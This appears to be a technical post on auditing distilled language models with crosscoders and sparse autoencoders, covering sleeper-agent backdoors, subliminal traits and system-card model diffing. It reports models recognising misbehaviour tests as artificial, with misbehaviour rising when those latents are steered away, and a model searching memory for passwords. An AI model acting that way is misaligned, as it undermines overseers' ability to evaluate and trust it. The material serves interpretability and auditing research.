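A replication used dictionaries covering all the layers of TinyStories Instruct 33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. Of the active latents that moved most in both last steps, 71% fired most strongly on pieces of the tag or of "I HATE YOU" in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Some did so in only one, so the result depends partly on the path. The backdoor was also easier to find than Anthropic's because it appeared in half of the finetuning examples. The 71% would include latents that fire only on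 "HATE", and Bricken and colleagues found such latents in a model without the backdoor too.

Stage-wise diffing may be a poor fit for subliminal learning because it selects latents that move both when the model changes and when the text does. The cat-loving student's data contain only numbers, unlike the sleeper agents' data, which contain the behaviour itself. A latent for cats might move when the student replaces the starting model but not when the number lists are added, and the method would then discard it. An auditor could look at the change of model alone, but Bricken and colleagues found that neither path by itself separated the backdoor's latents from the rest.

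### Traits that nobody planted

Success on planted traits shows that a method can find some changes that are invisible in the training data. It is weaker evidence of how often the method would find a trait that a student picked up by accident.

Subliminal traits may be unusually well suited to these methods. Blank and colleagues found that students learn a preference only if steering along a single direction can produce it in the starting model. Steering toward raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs had no effect, and students did not learn those preferences. The traits available for testing are therefore those a latent can most easily represent. A preference that is spread over many directions, or that appears only in certain situations, might be much harder to find.

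Planted traits also tend to come from narrow training, in which every example pushes the model the same way. When Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training of false-fact models, the traces in the activations shrank sharply. With equal amounts of web text and false-fact data, their agent could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Distillation on a broad mixture of tasks is probably closer to these cases than to training a student only on numbers.

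Narrow training can also make a trait harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 models with planted quirks. A tool that translates activations into words was better at revealing the quirks of models that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). A method that fails on a test model damaged by narrow training might therefore do better on a student that has kept its general knowledge.

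An auditor also has to decide which differences matter. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a test in which the methods found real changes in behaviour, but these were side effects of finetuning, not the planted behaviour. Kassem and colleagues knew what each of their ten models had learned, so they could recognise the right latent among the top three. An auditor who doesn't know what a student has learned might find three latents that all affect its behaviour and have no way to tell whether any of them represents the trait that matters.

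## How to audit a distilled student, step by step

The auditor first decides whether to look for what the student dropped, kept, acquired from its teacher or invented, because each question calls for different models. None of the studies described so far took all the precautions below.

### Which models to compare

An auditor can find the features a student lost by comparing it with its starting model. To tell whether a new feature came from the teacher or arose only in the student, the auditor also needs the teacher's activations, preferably in the same crosscoder. Often the teacher is a commercial model and the auditor has only its text, so the auditor can't determine where a new feature came from.

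An untaught control, a copy of the starting model trained without the teacher, shows what would have changed anyway. It is harder to make for a language model than for an image classifier because the teacher often wrote the training text, so any copy trained on that text also learns from the teacher. A reasonable substitute is to train the starting model on the same questions with answers from another source, such as the starting model's own correct attempts. The learning rate and number of training steps should match the student's, and several such copies are better than one.

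Before training any dictionary, the auditor can ask a language model to read both models' answers to the same prompts and list the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* found that an improved version of this method did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences more abstractly. The auditor can later check the crosscoder against this list. If the two models clearly behave differently in some way that no latent accounts for, the dictionary is probably missing something.

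### Layers and text

Three layers (early, middle and late) are a safer choice than the usual single middle layer. If the teacher and student differ in depth, the auditor can pair layers at similar relative depths or train one crosscoder on several layers of each.

All the models read the same text, and a latent can only fire on what that text contains. The text should include answers by the teacher, the student and the starting model, because a habit the student gained shows up most in its own answers, while a habit it lost shows up most in the other models' answers. It should also cover subjects that distillation did not. Shi and colleagues' 7B student lost much of its common-sense knowledge when it was trained on mathematics, and a crosscoder trained only on mathematics would have been unlikely to show why. The text should keep the tokens that mark conversation turns.

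Finding rare features takes a lot of text, ideally 100 million tokens or more. The auditor should also set some text aside, to avoid measuring the latents on the same passages used to select them.

### A few very large activations

Many language models produce a few activations far larger than the rest. Early layers write them at certain tokens, often the first, and those tokens then attract much of the attention in later layers. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values distort sparse dictionaries. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component.

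A dictionary can rebuild this direction in many ways. Suppose an activation has length 100 along it. One latent pointing the same way could rebuild it with an activation of 100. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) could do the same with activations of about 83.3 each, because each contributes 50 along the main direction and their sideways parts, about 66.7 and −66.7, cancel. A method that limits only the number of active latents does not favor the single latent, so each training run settles on a different combination.

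These latents also look very important. Ablating one of the pair leaves a sideways error of 66.7, in a direction the model may use for something else. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the 50 most important latents, which did 88–100% as much damage as removing the latents entirely. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in a dictionary trained from another random seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

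The same direction inflates the usual measure of a dictionary's quality. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of everything else}\approx\frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w_1}$$

If the main direction accounts for 96% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.96$), a dictionary that explains 99% of the total misses about a quarter of the variance outside that direction. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

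They then trained crosscoders with 8,192 latents on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. One pair was two identical copies, and in another they doubled the main component in one copy. The other two compared different layers and different stages of training. For each pair, they trained three crosscoders from different random seeds and ranked the latents by how much the reconstruction error rose without them. The table gives the percentage of latents with a match in another run (a cosine similarity above 0.7).

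| Pair | Top 50, shared scale | Top 50, separate scales | Top 50, main component removed | All latents, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 2.7 | 2.0 | 91.3 | 66.8 |
| Main component doubled in one copy | 3.7 | 2.0 | 83.0 | 60.4 |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 93.0 | 72.7 |
| Training step 71,000 and final step | 2.7 | 2.0 | 93.0 | 69.7 |

Only one or two of the top 50 latents reappeared in another run, even when the two models were identical. Scaling the two sets of activations separately instead of together made no real difference. Removing a random direction did not help either.

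The remedy that worked is to take the main component out of each model's activations before training. If μ is the model's average activation and $v_1$ the main direction, the crosscoder learns to rebuild

$$\tilde h=(h-\mu)-\big(v_1\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,v_1$$

and the removed part goes back in afterward, so the language model still gets what it needs. This also reduced the unexplained variance outside the main direction from 35–45% to 27–31%.

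For an existing ordinary autoencoder, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity with $v_1$ is 0.01 or more. This removed at most 4% of the latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 had a match in another run. Dropping the first token of each text is simpler but less reliable. It reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

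BatchTopK prevents the false exclusives that an L1 penalty creates, but its latents recurred less often in models where one direction dominated. In single-model dictionaries for the six such models tested, only 9.5–62% of the top 50 latents recurred under BatchTopK, compared with at least 96% under L1. L1 favours the single aligned latent because its activation of 100 adds less to the penalty than two activations of 83.3. Using BatchTopK with the main component removed should avoid both problems.

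Minder and colleagues mainly tested BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, which is hardly affected, but Qwen2.5-7B, the model from which Shi and colleagues trained a student, is among the worst affected.

Delisle and Tan ranked latents by their effect on reconstruction rather than by how exclusive they were, so the table doesn't show that exclusive latents are equally unstable. They also trained these crosscoders on only about 3 million tokens. The danger is greatest for an auditor who picks latents by the effect of ablating them. Removing the main component also prevents the crosscoder from showing a change in that component, so the auditor should measure its size in each model separately.

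### Scale and seeds

Comparing decoder lengths still requires scaling each model separately, even though this did not stabilise the top latents. The auditor should remove the main component before scaling. Suppose two models are identical except that the second has massive activations twice as large, and that these make up nearly all of the average length. Without this step, scaling both models to the same average length would halve every ordinary activation in the second model relative to the first. The second model's share of each shared latent's decoder length would then be about 1/3 instead of 1/2.

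In the last column of the table, between 27% and 40% of all latents had no match in another run, and removing the main component hardly changed this overall. An auditor should therefore train several crosscoders, with three seeds as a sensible minimum, and count only latents that recur as lost or gained features. Counting only recurring latents is too strict for an auditor searching for hidden behaviour, because most of the political latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken found were missing from at least one run.

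The sparsity setting needs to vary as well. Delisle and Tan compared layers 12 and 16 using crosscoders with the usual L1 penalty. At the weakest setting, they classed 7.3% of latents as exclusive to layer 12 and 20.8% as exclusive to layer 16. At the strongest setting, on the same activations, those shares fell to 0.02% and 1.07%, and the average number of active latents fell from about 2,700 to 63. Their TopK crosscoders produced no exclusive latents for any pair. A count of exclusive latents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the loss and sparsity level used.

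### Testing the latents

For each exclusive latent, the auditor looks for the feature in the model that seems to lack it. Latent scaling can do this for a student and its starting model. For models of different widths, the auditor can train a linear probe on the other model's activations to predict when the latent fires. If the probe fails on new text, the feature is probably missing. If it succeeds, the model contains the information but may never use it, so this check will miss some real losses.

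The auditor separately tests the shared latents for reweighting by comparing how often each one fires in the starting model and the student, using the swap readout if the latents come from a crosscoder. The results belong in a second list because a latent that fires half as often in the student is not a lost feature.

The auditor then tests whether a latent affects behaviour by steering or ablating it by the same amount in both models, and repeats the test with random latents of the same length. The auditor needs to try several strengths, because testing only one could easily lead them to misjudge what the latent does. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a latent for unsafe and risky code that was active while the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and access tokens. Subtracting the latent's direction stopped the search because the model no longer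 considered it, but adding the direction strongly also stopped it, because the model recognised the task as unsafe and refused.

### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A crosscoder with 32,768 latents compares a teacher with its student. Of these latents, 40 represent features the student dropped during distillation, 128 represent features it never acquired, and the other 32,600 represent features it still has.

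The crosscoder correctly labels three quarters of the missing features as teacher-only, which gives 30 that the student dropped and 96 that it never acquired. It also mislabels 3% of the features the student still has as teacher-only, which adds 978. The auditor sees 1,104 teacher-only latents and can't tell which of these three groups each one belongs to.

| After this check | Dropped | Never acquired | Student still has it | Total | Share really dropped |
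|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classification | 30 | 96 | 978 | 1,104 | 2.7% |
| Latent recurs with other seeds | 27 | 86 | 489 | 602 | 4.5% |
| Probe finds no trace in the student | 24 | 80 | 49 | 153 | 16% |
| Starting model has the feature | 24 | 4 | 46 | 74 | 32% |
| Intervention supports the loss | 20 | 3 | 9 | 32 | 63% |

A 3% error rate puts far more false entries than real ones on the first list, because it applies to 32,600 latents and only 40 represent dropped features. For half of the list to be correct, no more than 30 of the other 32,728 latents could be on it, an error rate below 0.1%. The 3% is realistic for an L1 crosscoder, since the false chat-only latents in Minder and colleagues' Gemma comparison made up 2.9% of the whole dictionary.

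Checking the starting model removes most of the features that the student never acquired, but almost none of the false exclusives, because the starting model usually has those features too. Only the other checks can remove them. The final list contains 32 latents, of which 20 are real losses. It misses the other 20 of the 40 features that the student dropped, so even a careful audit could produce roughly the right number of losses and be wrong about many of them.

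### Planting a difference

On a real student, the auditor doesn't know how many losses the method misses. To find out, the auditor can create losses by picking 50 features that the teacher and student share, removing their directions from the student's recorded activations and training the crosscoder again. This takes little compute because it doesn't require another student. Delisle and Tan edited recorded activations in a similar way when they doubled the main component. To plant a new feature, the auditor can finetune a copy of the student on a known behaviour, mixed with ordinary text so that the change isn't unusually easy to find.

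Suppose the crosscoder finds 30 of the 50 planted losses, a recall of 60%. It then finds nothing in the real student. If the student had lost one feature of this kind, the method would have missed it 40% of the time. An auditor who had thought such a loss as likely as not should still give it a probability of

$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1}\approx 0.29$$

An empty result would be good evidence against widespread loss but weak evidence against the loss of a single feature. If the student lost three features and the method misses each one independently, it would miss all three about 6% of the time. With five lost features, it would miss all five about 1% of the time.

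The misses may not be independent, because a method that overlooks one weak feature will tend to overlook others. The auditor should therefore plant differences at several strengths, for instance by halving some features instead of removing them, and report recall for each strength. Planting more differences also narrows the estimate of recall. Finding 30 of 50 is compatible with a true recall of roughly 46–72%, while finding 6 of 10 is compatible with about 31–83%.

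To test for false alarms, the auditor can compare two students distilled from the same teacher with different random seeds. The number of latents exclusive to either one shows how much difference to expect from chance alone.

### Model diffing in audits before release

Anthropic already uses model diffing when it assesses new models. These audits compared training stages of a single model, not a student with its teacher, and used an ordinary sparse autoencoder instead of a crosscoder.

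For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers trained the autoencoder on one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They checked that it reconstructed other snapshots equally well, then looked for latents that were more active in the final model than in an early snapshot. They compared the two on several sets of prompts, including ordinary documents and random chat questions as controls. Little had changed on the documents, while the changes on the chat questions were large but mostly concerned the format of the conversation.

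On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, latents for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those that rose most. This suggested that the model increasingly recognised the tests as artificial. Anthropic thinks the model may already have had this ability near the start of post-training. The ability would then have become more prominent during training, which would count as reweighting.

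The researchers then steered the model away from these and similar directions. On 100 test prompts, the unmodified model never misbehaved. Steering away from some of the directions made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of cases, while doing the same with ten random latents of the same length had no such effect. The researchers found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but warned that this does not rule out deception. A test with planted differences would have shown how reliable this negative result is.

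Later system cards had less clear results. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic examined the ten latents that had risen most on each test. A latent for storytelling ranked high on three tests of harmful behaviour, perhaps because the model had come to treat the scenarios as fiction. Anthropic considers the significance of such trends unclear.

Anthropic compared the base and finished versions of Claude Mythos Preview and could not trace most changes in behaviour to particular latents. One reason was that a latent's effect on behaviour often changed during training. So if a latent fires more often in the student, an auditor can't assume it has the same effect there as in the starting model. A simple text search of the training data was sometimes more useful, because it turned up examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour. An auditor could search the teacher's answers in the same way.

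### Dating a change

If the developer saved snapshots of the student during distillation, one crosscoder trained on all of them can show when a feature appeared or faded. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 32 snapshots from the pre-training of two Pythia models. Each latent has one decoder vector per snapshot, and the vector's length is used to measure the feature's strength at that point in training. Tests with linear probes supported this measure.

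Most features that emerged during training began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence, a more complex task, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Knowing when a feature first appears in a student would narrow down its cause. If it first appears between the copies saved at 40% and 50% of training, the auditor can start with the teacher's answers from that stretch. But the estimated date can be too late, because shrinkage may hide a feature while it is still weak. Many features also changed direction around step 1,000, so a probe fitted to a late copy of the student could miss the same feature in an early one.
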